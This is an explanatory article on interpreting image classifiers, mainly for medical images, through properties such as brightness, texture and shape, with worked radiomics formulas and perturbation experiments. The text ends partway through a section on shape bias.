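# Explaining image-classifier predictions by brightness, intensity, texture and other readable image properties

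## What a readable explanation adds to a heatmap

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of several fixed classes, such as "melanoma" or "benign mole". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples rather than following a rule that someone wrote down. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence build methods that describe what such a classifier's output depends on. The most common result is a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the pixels or regions to which the method attributes the prediction. A smaller group of methods describes the prediction in terms of image properties, which are visible qualities that a person can name, such as brightness, contrast, hue, saturation, texture and shape.

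In a hypothetical case, a dermatologist photographs a dark patch on a patient's back, and a classifier gives it a melanoma score of 0.91. The heatmap is red over the whole patch and blue everywhere else. From this, the dermatologist learns that the classifier relied on the patch rather than the ruler at the edge of the picture. But the patch has several shades of brown, a ragged border and a streaky surface, and the heatmap doesn't show which of these affected the score. An explanation by image properties might show that giving the patch one even colour lowers the score to 0.35, smoothing the border lowers it to 0.87, and blurring the surface pattern leaves it at 0.91. The dermatologist can compare these effects with her own grounds for a diagnosis, and can object if she knows that some of the brown comes from an ointment.

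In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks to tell melanomas from moles in a public collection of skin photographs. All 30 mistook one mole for a melanoma. Its heatmap, drawn with the widely used method Grad-CAM, hid almost the entire lesion, and they judged the explanation clinically meaningless. The mole contained more than one type of pigment network (a mesh of brown lines), which can be a marker of melanoma. This might explain the error, but the heatmap could not show whether it did.

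Heatmaps are harder to interpret for skin images than for other images. *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020) points out that the signs of skin disease sometimes overlap and usually spread over the whole image, whereas a car has its headlights and tyres in particular places. Marking a headlight on a heatmap is therefore nearly enough to identify it. In *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Wang, Karaman and colleagues (2024) distinguish "localizability", which is where the decisive features are, from "visual recognizability", which is what they are, for instance a matter of brightness or texture. They credit heatmaps with localizability only. A method can provide both. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) produces heatmaps that show where each of several automatically discovered concepts appears and how it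 contributes to the prediction. A concept here is a property or finding that people can name and that an explanation uses as its unit.

### From pixels to class scores

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each storing one number in a grey image or three (red, green and blue) in a colour image. A convolutional neural network, long the standard design for images, passes this grid through a series of layers. Each layer has many filters, which are small tables of weights, often three by three, that the network slides across the grid. At every position, it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products.

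A 3 × 3 filter might have −1 in each cell of its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. The products of these weights and the pixel values sum to zero over an even patch of skin. The sum is 3 × 200 − 3 × 50 = 450 where a dark area of value 50 on the left meets a light area of value 200 on the right. The filter therefore responds to vertical edges that are dark on the left. The network usually sets negative sums to zero, an operation called ReLU. The resulting numbers are called activations, and one filter's grid of activations is a feature map.

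Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier layers, so their activations can respond to combinations of edges, then to larger patterns. Training sets the filter weights. *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Decision Support for Skin Lesion Classification* (2018) shows what feature maps responded to in one trained skin-lesion network. Some had high activations along the lesion's border, others on darker regions inside it, and others on pale skin or on pink skin with vessel-like structures. A few responded to reflections, gel or rulers. The network contains only numbers, so people supplied these descriptions by inspecting the maps.

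In a common design, the network averages each of its last feature maps to a single number. To score a class, it multiplies each average by a weight for that class and adds the products. A final step converts the scores of all classes into probabilities that add up to one.

Many explanation methods also need the gradient, which measures how sensitive the class score is to small changes. If raising one activation by 0.01 raises the melanoma score by 0.03, the derivative of the score with respect to that activation is 3. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for every activation in a layer, or for every pixel. A computer calculates them all in one backward pass through the network, starting from the score. The gradient describes only small changes around one image, so it does not determine how the score would change if the lesion lost all its colour.

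Grad-CAM combines activations and gradients. In the formulation that Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis*, set out, it first gives each feature map Aₖ a weight, the average of the gradient over that map's N cells:

wₖ = (1/N) Σ ∂s/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here s is the class score and (i, j) a position in the grid. The method then adds up the weighted feature maps at each position and discards negative totals:

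heat(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

This second sum removes information about the property. Suppose one feature map responds to dark colour and another to ragged edges, and both have an activation of 2 at some position. A network with weights of 4 for colour and 1 for edges gets a heat of 8 + 2 = 10 there, and a network with the weights swapped gets 2 + 8 = 10. The two heatmaps agree at that position even though colour dominates the first prediction and edges dominate the second. Keeping the feature maps separate would not be enough to identify the property, since the maps are unlabelled and one map may respond to several unrelated patterns.

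### The properties in words

Intensity is the numerical value stored at a pixel. It has a physical unit in a computed tomography (CT) scan, where it records how strongly the tissue absorbs X-rays, but not in a photograph. Brightness is how light an image or region looks, and researchers usually approximate it by the mean intensity as displayed. A radiologist can change the display settings of a CT scan to make the lung look lighter or darker without changing the stored intensities.

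Contrast is how much intensity varies across an image. Fog lowers it, and a black mole on pale skin raises it. Hue is the kind of colour, such as red, yellow or blue, and saturation is how vivid the colour is, from grey to pure. Pink and strong red can have the same hue but different saturation.

Texture is the fine, repeated spatial pattern of intensities, which can be smooth, coarse, striped or speckled. A fine chessboard and a square with one black half and one white half have the same mean and overall spread of intensities but different textures, because texture depends on how the intensities are arranged. Shape describes the outline of a region, including its size, its roundness and how regular its edge is. Fixed formulas can turn most of these properties into numbers. Clinical concepts often combine several of them. An "atypical pigment network", for example, involves colour, texture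 and the form of the lines.

### Scope and timing of an explanation

An explanation is local if it concerns a single prediction and global if it describes the classifier's behaviour over many images. A heatmap is local, and so were the properties listed for the dermatologist's photograph. But properties are easier to collect across patients, because "irregular border" means the same thing in every picture, unlike a red area at the upper left. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* reports the properties that a skin-lesion classifier predicted most often. For moles, these were uniform colour, well-defined borders and smooth texture. For melanomas, they were multiple colours, irregular borders, an atypical pigment network and an ulcerated surface.

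Post-hoc methods such as Grad-CAM explain a classifier after training, without changing it. Other classifiers have their explanation built in. The system in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* learned from dermatologists' annotations to predict named characteristics of a lesion, and it infers melanoma when it detects at least two melanoma characteristics. The diagnosis therefore depends directly on the characteristics the system detects, but how the network recognises each one from the pixels remains opaque.

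### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can convince an expert and still be wrong about the classifier. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, Aktas, Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and Bagci (2026) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how well an explanation fits what a clinician expects, and faithfulness is how well it reflects the model's computation.

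A heatmap can look plausible without reflecting how the network made its prediction. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues progressively replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, and several heatmap methods went on producing similar maps. Those maps therefore reflected edges and textures in the image far more than anything the network had learned. Such a map would be especially persuasive in dermatology because, as Young and colleagues note, features at a lesion's border often count as diagnostic for melanoma. A map that only traced edges would thus seem to show a medical reason for the prediction. Grad-CAM was among the few methods that passed this check, and it passed again when Young and colleagues tested it on their own networks.

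Conversely, an explanation can be faithful to the network but clinically unwelcome. A pneumothorax is a collapse of the lung caused by air in the chest, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, which shows up on the X-ray. Aktas and colleagues recount that some networks that appeared to detect pneumothorax relied on the drain. The drain is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. An explanation that named the drain would describe the network accurately, and it would show that the network is least useful for untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

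Asking clinicians whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues, 2023), two dermatologists scored heatmaps of 100 melanomas for agreement with three clinical criteria: asymmetry, border irregularity and uneven colour. Even a perfect score would not show that the network used any of these criteria.

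### Presence, correlation and cause

"The classifier chose melanoma because of the irregular border" is a causal claim, but writers often support it with evidence showing only that the lesion has an irregular border or that irregular borders correlate with melanoma predictions.

Anyone can see that a property is present by looking at the image. For instance, *Explainable AI framework for skin lesion imaging based cancer detection* describes irregular edges and uneven pigmentation in a lesion alongside its Grad-CAM map, but that description would be just as true if the classifier had used neither property.

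Correlation requires many images, and it misleads when properties occur together. Suppose a classifier predicts melanoma exactly when a lesion's border is irregular, and half of 200 lesions have irregular borders. Of the 100 irregular lesions, 80 have several colours, but only 20 of the 100 regular ones do. The classifier then predicts melanoma for 80% of the multicoloured lesions and 20% of the single-coloured ones, so colour correlates strongly with its predictions even though it doesn't use colour.

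Statistical control can remove part of this confusion. In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) tested whether features remained related to the predictions of two skin-lesion classifiers when the true diagnosis was held fixed. They concluded that the classifiers used asymmetry, border and dermoscopic structures (patterns visible under a skin microscope), but not lesion colour. They also concluded that the classifiers used the patient's age, skin colour and the presence of colourful patches in the picture. The test removes any correlation that arises only because melanomas tend to have both the feature and a high score. It cannot rule out that the classifiers use an unmeasured property that accompanies the feature among lesions with the same diagnosis. For example, a network that receives only pixels has no direct access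 to the patient's age, so it must use something visible that changes with age.

An experimenter can show that a property affects a prediction by changing only that property and running the classifier again. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and Jackson, 2026) applies this approach to concepts. It finds images that contain a concept, locates the concept in each image, masks that region and measures how much the classifier's output changes. This is direct evidence that the masked region mattered. But masking removes the region's colour, texture and outline together and replaces them with something artificial, so a claim about one property needs a more selective edit.

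Heatmap users may be tempted to assume which image property a network relies on without testing it. *Deep Learning Multi-Modal Melanoma Detection* compares the Grad-CAM maps of one benign and one malignant lesion and infers that its network appears to rely mainly on differences in the border. It treats this as evidence that the network is reliable, because dermatologists examine borders too. But the border is also where the lesion's colour changes to that of the skin and where one texture meets another, so the network could also be using colour or texture to produce the same maps.

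### How common such explanations are

Concept-based explanations are rare in published medical work. The best available count comes from *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to the end of 2024 and found 7 (1.9%) whose main modelling approach was concept-based, prototype-based or causal. Not all 7 explain predictions by named properties, because a prototype-based model compares the image with typical examples it has learned.

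The figure of 7 also leaves out some studies that explain predictions by image properties. It counts studies by type of model, and the review assigned each study to a single type. The review mentions concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts first and derive the class from them alone, both in this group and among the 37 hybrid models. The review counts types of explanation separately. Of the 371 studies, 305 relied on post-hoc methods, and 163 of those used visualizations such as heatmaps. Another 111 used feature-relevance scores. Some of these scores explain predictions by image properties because they rank radiomic features, which are numbers that a fixed formula computes from a region of a scan to describe its intensity, texture or shape. Seven more post-hoc studies (the matching number is a coincidence) gave explanations in text, several of them in standard clinical descriptors.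 The true share of property-based explanations is therefore higher than 1.9%, but the published categories do not allow an exact figure.

The review covers only radiology. It excludes microscope slides of tissue and dermatoscope photographs of skin, so it gives no rate for the skin-lesion studies above.

Evidence that the explanations are faithful is even scarcer. Of the 371 studies, 193 reported some validation of their explanations. In 104 of these, the validation came mainly from experts or users, who typically judged whether the explanation seemed reasonable. Ten relied on quantitative metrics, but Fotopoulos and colleagues observe that such metrics mostly assessed the quality of the predictions, not the explanations.

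## Turning brightness, texture and shape into numbers

An explanation that attributes a prediction to a smooth texture needs a way to measure smoothness. Researchers use fixed formulas for this, and they call their large-scale use on medical scans radiomics. *Image biomarker standardisation initiative* (Zwanenburg, Leger and colleagues, 2016) defines 172 such measures on behalf of an international group that wanted different programs to compute them the same way.

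Two 4×4 images show how the main formulas work. Each row of image A is 0 1 0 1, and each row of image B is 0 0 1 1. If 0 is black and 1 is white, A has thin vertical stripes, while B is black on the left half and white on the right.

### Intensity

For a region of N pixels with intensities xₖ, the basic measures are:

mean: μ = (1/N) Σₖ xₖ

variance: σ² = (1/N) Σₖ (xₖ − μ)²

entropy: H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

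Here pᵢ is the share of pixels with grey level i. The mean approximates brightness, and the variance measures contrast. Entropy is zero when all pixels have the same grey level, and highest when they are spread evenly over the available levels.

Images A and B each have eight black and eight white pixels, so both have a mean of 0.5, a variance of 0.25 and an entropy of 1 bit. None of these formulas depends on where the pixels are, so a chessboard and a random scatter of the same pixels have the same entropy, even though the scatter looks more disordered.

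### Co-occurrence

Texture measures have to take position into account. To build a co-occurrence matrix, a program picks a direction and a distance, usually one pixel, and counts how often grey level i lies next to grey level j. It counts each pair both ways round, so the table is symmetric, and then divides by the total to get proportions p(i, j). For horizontal neighbours, the two images give:

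| Pair of grey levels | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1 and 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Three common texture measures summarise this table:

contrast = Σ (i − j)² p(i, j)

homogeneity = Σ p(i, j) / (1 + |i − j|)

correlation = Σ (i − μ)(j − μ) p(i, j) / σ²

In the last formula, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the grey levels in the counted pairs. In A, the grey levels in every pair differ by 1, so A's co-occurrence contrast is 1 and its homogeneity is 1/2. In B, they differ in only a third of the pairs, so B's co-occurrence contrast is 1/3 and its homogeneity is 2/3 + (1/3)/2, or about 0.83. The correlation is −1 for A, where a dark pixel always has light neighbours, and 1/3 for B.

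These measures separate two images that the intensity formulas could not, but some of them also change with brightness. Doubling every value in A, so that its rows become 0 2 0 2, raises its co-occurrence contrast from 1 to 4 and lowers its homogeneity from 1/2 to 1/3, although the stripes are the same. Correlation stays at −1 because its formula divides by the variance. A brighter lamp or a longer exposure multiplies a camera's raw values in the same way, so a difference in a "texture" number can be due to brightness. Adding 1 to every pixel also brightens the image, but it leaves all three measures unchanged because they depend only on differences between grey levels.

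Co-occurrence contrast also depends on direction. Vertical neighbours in A are always equal, so its vertical contrast is 0. Programs often combine the four directions of a flat image, or the 13 directions of a three-dimensional scan, so that turning the patient doesn't change the result. For A, the average over the four directions is 0.75, and it would be the same if the stripes ran horizontally.

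*Assessing radiomics feature stability with simulated CT acquisitions* (2022) describes two other tables. The run length matrix counts unbroken runs of one grey level along a line, and the size zone matrix counts connected patches of one grey level. Image A has 16 horizontal runs of length 1, and image B has 8 of length 2.

The names of these measures are less standard than the formulas. Zwanenburg and colleagues point out that some writers use "homogeneity" for a variant that divides by 1 + (i − j)² instead of 1 + |i − j|. The two variants agree on A and B, but for the doubled version of A the squared variant gives 0.2 and the other gives 0.33. "Energy" can mean the sum of squared intensities, the sum of squared grey-level proportions or the sum of squared entries in the co-occurrence matrix. *Benchmarking features from different radiomics toolkits / toolboxes using Image Biomarkers Standardization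 Initiative* (2020) relies on a glossary of matching names, which the researchers had to compile before they could compare programs.

### Laws' masks

Kenneth Laws measured texture with small filters that work like those in a convolutional network, except that he chose the weights by hand. (Researchers have since trained networks on images filtered in this way.) He built the filters from short lists of numbers, called vectors. *Standardised convolutional filtering for radiomics* (2020) gives five vectors of length five, which are as follows before scaling:

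| Vector | Numbers | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | local average |
| Edge | −1, −2, 0, 2, 1 | step from dark to light |
| Spot | −1, 0, 2, 0, −1 | small blob |
| Wave | −1, 2, 0, −2, 1 | undulation |
| Ripple | 1, −4, 6, −4, 1 | rapid alternation |

Two vectors make a 5 × 5 filter, or mask. One runs down the side and the other along the top, and each cell is the product of its two numbers. With Level down the side and Edge along the top, the mask is:

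| | −1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | −1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **4** | −4 | −8 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| **6** | −6 | −12 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| **4** | −4 | −8 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| **1** | −1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

This mask averages vertically and detects changes from left to right. Its cells add up to zero, so it gives zero on any even surface, however bright.

Suppose the stripes of image A continue over a larger picture. The rows under the mask are then all 0 1 0 1 0 or all 1 0 1 0 1. The Edge vector gives zero for both patterns, and the Ripple vector gives −8 and 8 respectively. Because the rows are identical, the Level vector multiplies these values by 16, the sum of its own numbers, so the Ripple filter's response alternates between −128 and 128. If the wider stripes of B continue as 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1, the Edge and Ripple masks both give responses of −32 and 32.

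The average response is zero in all these cases because positive and negative values cancel. Laws therefore added up the absolute values in a window around each pixel, typically 15 × 15 pixels, and called the result texture energy. The standard version divides this sum by the number of pixels in the window. A then has an Edge energy of 0 and a Ripple energy of 128, so a picture full of fine edges can have no Edge energy. For B, both energies are 32. Doubling the intensities also doubles every energy, so Laws' masks do not remove the problem with brightness.

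The masks are also sensitive to direction. A program can apply each mask at several rotations and keep the largest response at every pixel, which makes the result nearly independent of the image's orientation. According to *Standardised convolutional filtering for radiomics*, averaging the rotated responses is worse because it largely removes the sensitivity to direction that made the mask useful. Without that sensitivity, a filter cannot distinguish a small nodule from a vessel.

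### Shape

Shape measures use the outline of a region and ignore the intensities inside it. The area is the number of pixels in the region multiplied by the area of one pixel. In three dimensions, a program can measure volume by counting voxels, the small boxes that make up a scan, or by fitting a surface of triangles to the region and computing the volume it encloses. For a tiny test object, Zwanenburg and colleagues report 592 cubic millimetres by counting and 556 with the surface. The difference is negligible for regions with thousands of voxels.

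Eccentricity measures how elongated a region is. A program fits an ellipse to the region and computes

e = √(1 − (b/a)²)

where a is half the length of the ellipse and b is half its width. A circle has an eccentricity of 0, an ellipse 10 mm long and 6 mm wide has 0.8, and a very thin one has nearly 1. The value does not describe the border: a smooth mole and a ragged one can have the same eccentricity.

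Some shape measures also depend on size. A ball with a radius of 10 mm has a surface-to-volume ratio of 0.3 per millimetre, and one with a radius of 20 mm has a ratio of 0.15 per millimetre, although both have the same shape.

### Outlines, grey levels and display settings

These formulas are exact, but the results depend on choices people make before applying them, such as where to outline the region. If the outline includes only the left half of image B, the co-occurrence contrast drops from 1/3 to 0.

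The number of grey levels matters just as much. A CT scan can contain thousands of different intensities, and a co-occurrence matrix with a row for each would be almost empty, so programs first group intensities into bins. Two neighbouring pixels with intensities of 0 and 100 are ten levels apart if the bins are 10 units wide, but five if the bins are 20 units wide. With the wider bins, their contribution to the co-occurrence contrast falls from 100 to 25.

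Fixed-width bins preserve the original intensity scale. The alternative is to divide each region's own range, from its darkest to its brightest pixel, into a fixed number of bins. With two bins, image A and its doubled version become identical, and both have a co-occurrence contrast of 1. This removes the effect of brightness described above but makes the measure sensitive to outliers. If a single pixel in A had a value of 100, all the others would fall into the lower bin and the stripes would vanish.

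Some researchers compute each measure under several settings. *Assessing robustness of radiomic features by image perturbation* (2018) computes 25 co-occurrence measures with each of four fixed bin numbers and four fixed bin widths, for a total of 200. A statement such as "high co-occurrence contrast raised the score" is therefore incomplete without the settings.

The display window can also change the numbers. A CT viewer shows a chosen range of intensities, such as −160 to 240, with everything below it black and everything above it white. Two patches of lung with intensities of −850 and −700 then both appear black. A program that reads the stored scan still measures a difference of 150, but one that reads a picture exported with this window measures none.

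### CT and MRI

CT intensities have a physical scale, in Hounsfield units, on which water is 0 and air is about −1000. If the mean is 40 in one patient's liver and 60 in another's, then, apart from measurement error, the second liver absorbs X-rays more strongly. Ordinary magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) has no such scale. The same tissue can have twice the value on one scanner as on another, and intensities can drift from one side of an image to the other.

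Zwanenburg and colleagues consider the mean, variance and other intensity statistics meaningless when the intensity scale is arbitrary, as it is in raw MRI. For these scans, they recommend a fixed number of bins and advise against a fixed bin width. Researchers can rescale MRI scans to make them more comparable, but the result depends on the rescaling method. An explanation such as "the classifier responded to a bright tumour" is harder to compare across patients in MRI than in CT, because the tumour may be bright only relative to the rest of its own scan.

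### How reproducible the measures are

The standardisation group had several teams process a CT scan of one lung tumour under five sets of settings, which differed in such matters as the range of intensities they kept and whether they computed texture in two or three dimensions. Zwanenburg and colleagues report these ranges for the agreed values:

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (mm³) | 358,000 | 367,000 |
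| Mean intensity (Hounsfield units) | −49 | 13.4 |
| Intensity variance | 14,200 | 50,600 |
| Entropy (bits) | 2.94 | 3.73 |
| Co-occurrence contrast | 5.95 | 19.2 |
| Homogeneity | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Co-occurrence correlation | 0.58 | 0.87 |

The volume changed by less than 3%, while the co-occurrence contrast more than tripled. At least six teams using the same settings agreed on the value of 19.2 to within 0.7, so programming errors are probably not the cause. The mean was 13.4 when the lowest intensity left in the region was −500, and −49 when it was −939, so including more air probably explains much of the change in the mean. But these figures come from a single tumour and don't show how often such differences would alter a diagnosis. The volume would also have varied more if each team had drawn its own outline.

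Differences between scans add further variation. *Reproducibility and interpretability in radiomics* (2025), a critical review, lists voxel size, image reconstruction method, scanner manufacturer and the person who drew the outline as sources. Statistical correction after scanning helps only to a limited extent. A texture measure can therefore partly reflect which scanner was used, and a classifier may use that as a shortcut.

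The choice of measures is unstable as well. Radiomics studies often have more measures than patients, and many of the measures are nearly duplicates, so leaving out a few patients can change which measures a program selects as relevant. The review cites a survey of 23 models that predict how radiation affects the brain. No two models used exactly the same set of measures.

Welch and colleagues re-examined a well-known lung cancer model by Aerts and colleagues and found that tumour volume alone predicted outcomes as well as the full model did. Three of the model's four texture measures correlated strongly with volume. The formulas can easily produce such overlaps. For instance, the sum of squared intensities doubles when a tumour has twice as many voxels with the same mix of intensities. Explaining the model's predictions by "texture" would therefore have been misleading, because the model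 mostly measured size.

### Whether the names match what people see

A measure can be perfectly reproducible without corresponding to a visible quality. Suppose one striped pattern repeats the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1, so all its stripes are two pixels wide, and another repeats 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 1, which mixes stripes one and three pixels wide. In both patterns, half of the neighbouring pixel pairs differ over a long row, and the two co-occurrence matrices are identical. Every measure computed from these matrices is therefore the same for both patterns, although a person could easily see that only the first has regular stripes. Comparing pixels two steps apart would separate the patterns, so the problem is the chosen distance, not co-occurrence itself.

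A description in words can also fail to match what a formula computes. Mori, Omae and colleagues (2025), in *Cardiomyopathy Diagnosis Model from Endomyocardial Biopsy Specimens*, used texture measures to tell heart muscle diseases apart in microscope images. They explain each measure in plain words, and describe co-occurrence correlation as close to 0 when dark pixels surround bright ones. This is right for a few isolated bright pixels on a dark background, but in image A, where every bright pixel has dark neighbours to its left and right, the horizontal correlation is −1.

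Neural networks also represent texture, and researchers have compared these representations with human judgements more directly. One popular representation is the Gram matrix. Each entry multiplies the activations of two feature maps at every position and sums the products, so it is large when two patterns tend to occur in the same places. Like a co-occurrence matrix, the Gram matrix discards where in the image this happens.

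*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 networks on 5,640 photographs that people had sorted into 47 categories, such as "striped", "blotchy" and "woven". The researchers automatically grouped the photographs into 47 clusters with similar Gram matrices and measured how much information a photograph's cluster gave about its human category. A perfect match would have given about 5.5 bits, and the best result was about 2.7 bits. Later layers usually matched the human categories better than early ones.

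Networks that resemble the brain more closely in object recognition did not do better on texture either. Correlations between texture performance and seven scores of that resemblance lay between −0.03 and −0.26. None was statistically significant, though 12 networks are too few to rule out a modest relationship. The result also depends on the clustering. A classifier trained on the same Gram matrices might recover more of the human categories, because the matrices can contain the information without it dominating the distances between images. Still, the test gives little reason to assume that two textures a network represents as similar will look similar to a person.

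Experts disagree about whether texture formulas are easier to understand than networks. Ryan and Agaian (2025), in *Breast Cancer Detection Using Infrared Thermography*, argue that systems based on texture measures are easier to interpret because of their mathematical basis. *Reproducibility and interpretability in radiomics* argues the opposite, citing the measure "wavelet-LHL_glrlm_GrayLevelNonUniformityNormalized". To compute it, a program smooths the scan along two of its three axes, applies a filter that keeps only rapid changes along the other, counts runs of equal grey levels and measures how unevenly the runs are distributed over those levels. According to the review, a radiologist probably could not relate the result to anything in the scan.

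A short formula is useful because anyone can try it on simple images like A and B and see what changes its value. A mathematical definition alone does not make a property readable, since a neural network is also made of multiplications and additions. Testing on simple images works well for mean intensity, area or a single co-occurrence measure with stated settings. It works poorly for a run length measure of a filtered scan, and worse for a model that combines dozens of such measures. A radiologist can check "the lesion is larger and brighter" by looking at the scan, but if the explanation is a high value of a wavelet measure, she has to trust the program much as she would a network.

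## Altering one property and measuring the change in the prediction

An experimenter can test whether a classifier uses a property, such as texture, by altering it in an image and measuring the change in the prediction. Measuring the texture alone can't show this, because the value is the same whether or not the classifier uses it. In the hypothetical melanoma photograph, making the colour even lowered the score from 0.91 to 0.35. The method requires little knowledge of how the network works inside, but it does require a way to change one property without changing the others.

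### Five alterations of a bird photograph

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, used this method on ProtoPNet, a classifier of bird species. ProtoPNet compares parts of a photograph with prototypes, which are small patches of its training photographs, such as the head of one particular pelican. A convolutional network first turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid with 128 activations in each cell. For each prototype, ProtoPNet finds the cell whose activations are closest to the prototype's own and computes the similarity

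g = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

Here d is the squared distance between the two sets of activations, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The similarity is about 2.40 when d is 0.1 and about 0.69 when d is 1. ProtoPNet multiplies the similarities by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

ProtoPNet can therefore show its user which patch resembled which prototype. But if the prototype is the head of a white pelican, the user can't tell whether the resemblance came from the white neck, the orange beak or the beak's outline. To find out, Nauta and colleagues altered the photograph in five ways:

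| Property | Alteration |
|---|---|
| Contrast | blend every pixel with the photograph's mean grey value |
| Saturation | blend the photograph with a grey version of itself |
| Hue | shift every pixel's colour along the colour circle |
| Shape | displace the pixels along a sine wave, horizontally and vertically |
| Texture | smooth away fine detail with a noise-removal filter |

The local score of a property is the drop in similarity, g − ĝ, where g is the similarity before the alteration and ĝ is the similarity after it. Suppose a patch has a similarity of 3.0 to a prototype, which falls to 1.8 after the hue shift and to 2.9 after the sine-wave displacement. The local score is then 1.2 for hue and 0.1 for shape, so the patch resembled the prototype mainly because of its hue. The researchers compare the same cell before and after the alteration because the altered photograph might match the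 prototype somewhere else, and the score would then compare two different parts of the bird.

The logarithm makes local scores harder to compare between photographs than between properties. The similarity drops by about 0.61 when an alteration increases the distance from 0.1 to 0.2, but by only about 0.05 when the distance increases from 1 to 1.1. Each score also concerns a single prototype. How much a change in similarity affects the species score depends on that prototype's weight, and other prototypes may respond differently to the same alteration.

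The global score describes a prototype over all training photographs. A plain average of the local scores would be misleading, because many photographs contain nothing like the prototype. If the prototype is a yellow beak, shifting the hue of a photograph with no such beak barely changes an already low similarity, however much the prototype depends on yellow. Nauta and colleagues therefore weight each local score by the original similarity:

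global score = Σₖ (gₖ − ĝₖ) gₖ / Σₖ gₖ

Suppose the hue shift lowers the similarity by 2 in a photograph where it started at 4, and by 0.1 in one where it started at 0.5. The global score is (2 × 4 + 0.1 × 0.5) / (4 + 0.5), or about 1.79. The plain mean of the two drops is 1.05.

These scores depend on how strongly the experimenter alters the image, so it would be unfair to compare a slight loss of contrast with a complete change of hue. Nauta and colleagues adjusted each alteration until it moved the network's activations by the same mean distance, 0.0002, over the training photographs. They chose this distance so that people could clearly see the changes but the altered photographs stayed close to the originals in the network's representation.

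This makes the alterations comparable in their effect on the network's activations, but it also removes some information a user might want. If a network barely responded to saturation, the procedure would strengthen the saturation change until the activations moved as far as they did for hue. The scores can still show that one prototype depends more on hue than another does, but they are a poor guide to whether the network as a whole is more sensitive to hue or to saturation.

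Nauta and colleagues left brightness out of their five properties because people recognise objects at very different light levels during the day, and human vision is more sensitive to contrast than to absolute luminance. A network, however, may well respond to brightness. The contrast alteration does not test this, since blending an image with its own mean leaves the mean unchanged. In a CT scan, the mean intensity of a region can be a sign of disease, so an experimenter would want to add a sixth alteration that raises or lowers every pixel by the same amount.

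### What the bird prototypes responded to

The researchers trained ProtoPNet on 5,994 photographs of 200 species, with 2,000 prototypes, ten per species. It classified 78.3% of the test photographs correctly. The global scores for saturation and contrast were small and varied little between prototypes. The scores for shape, texture and especially hue varied widely, so hue was decisive for some prototypes and nearly irrelevant to others. Even prototypes that look alike can depend on different properties. For one photograph of a white pelican, a prototype of that species matched mostly because of shape and contrast, another because of texture and two more because of hue.

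One prototype shows webbed feet. Its global score was high for hue and low for shape, although a person would probably assume that it represents the shape of the feet. Nauta and colleagues looked up the test photographs of other species most similar to this prototype and found red feet. Another prototype shows a red eye, but its hue score was fairly low, and some of its closest matches had black eyes. The matches shared a pattern of dark and light stripes around the eye. This evidence is useful because it comes from unaltered photographs, but the researchers checked only a few prototypes this way.

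They also computed all global scores again from the test photographs, to see whether the explanations held for new images. They report that a Welch t-test confirmed that there was no significant difference, with p-values below "3.5^-11". Those p-values contradict that conclusion. The p-value in a Welch test is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the two groups have the same mean, so a tiny p-value is evidence that the means differ. The printed number is probably a misprint for 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹, but even taken literally it is about one in a million, which leads to the same conclusion.

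The difference could still be small. With 2,000 prototypes in each group, the means need to differ by only about a fifth of a standard deviation to give a p-value of 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Some difference would also be unsurprising, because every prototype is a patch of a training photograph and so has a near-perfect match in the training set. The p-values may instead have come from a test of correlation, where tiny values would support the claim. Either way, comparing means is a weak check, because the mean over all prototypes can stay the same even if half the scores rise and half fall. Comparing each prototype's score on the training photographs with its own score on the test photographs would be better.

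### Images with conflicting shape and texture

Researchers have also altered images to describe a whole network instead of a single prediction. The best-known example is *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018), which studied convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. At the time, many researchers believed that such networks recognised objects by their shape.

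To test this, they used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image in the style of another. It adjusts the pixels until the Gram matrices resemble those of the texture image, while the activations in a later layer still resemble those of the shape image. One resulting image shows a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers, assigned this image a 63.9% probability of being an "Indian elephant". Almost all the remaining probability went to "indri" (a lemur) and "black swan", so the cat's outline had practically no effect on the prediction.

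The full test set has 1,280 such images in 16 everyday categories. Researchers summarise a network's answers as its shape bias:

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

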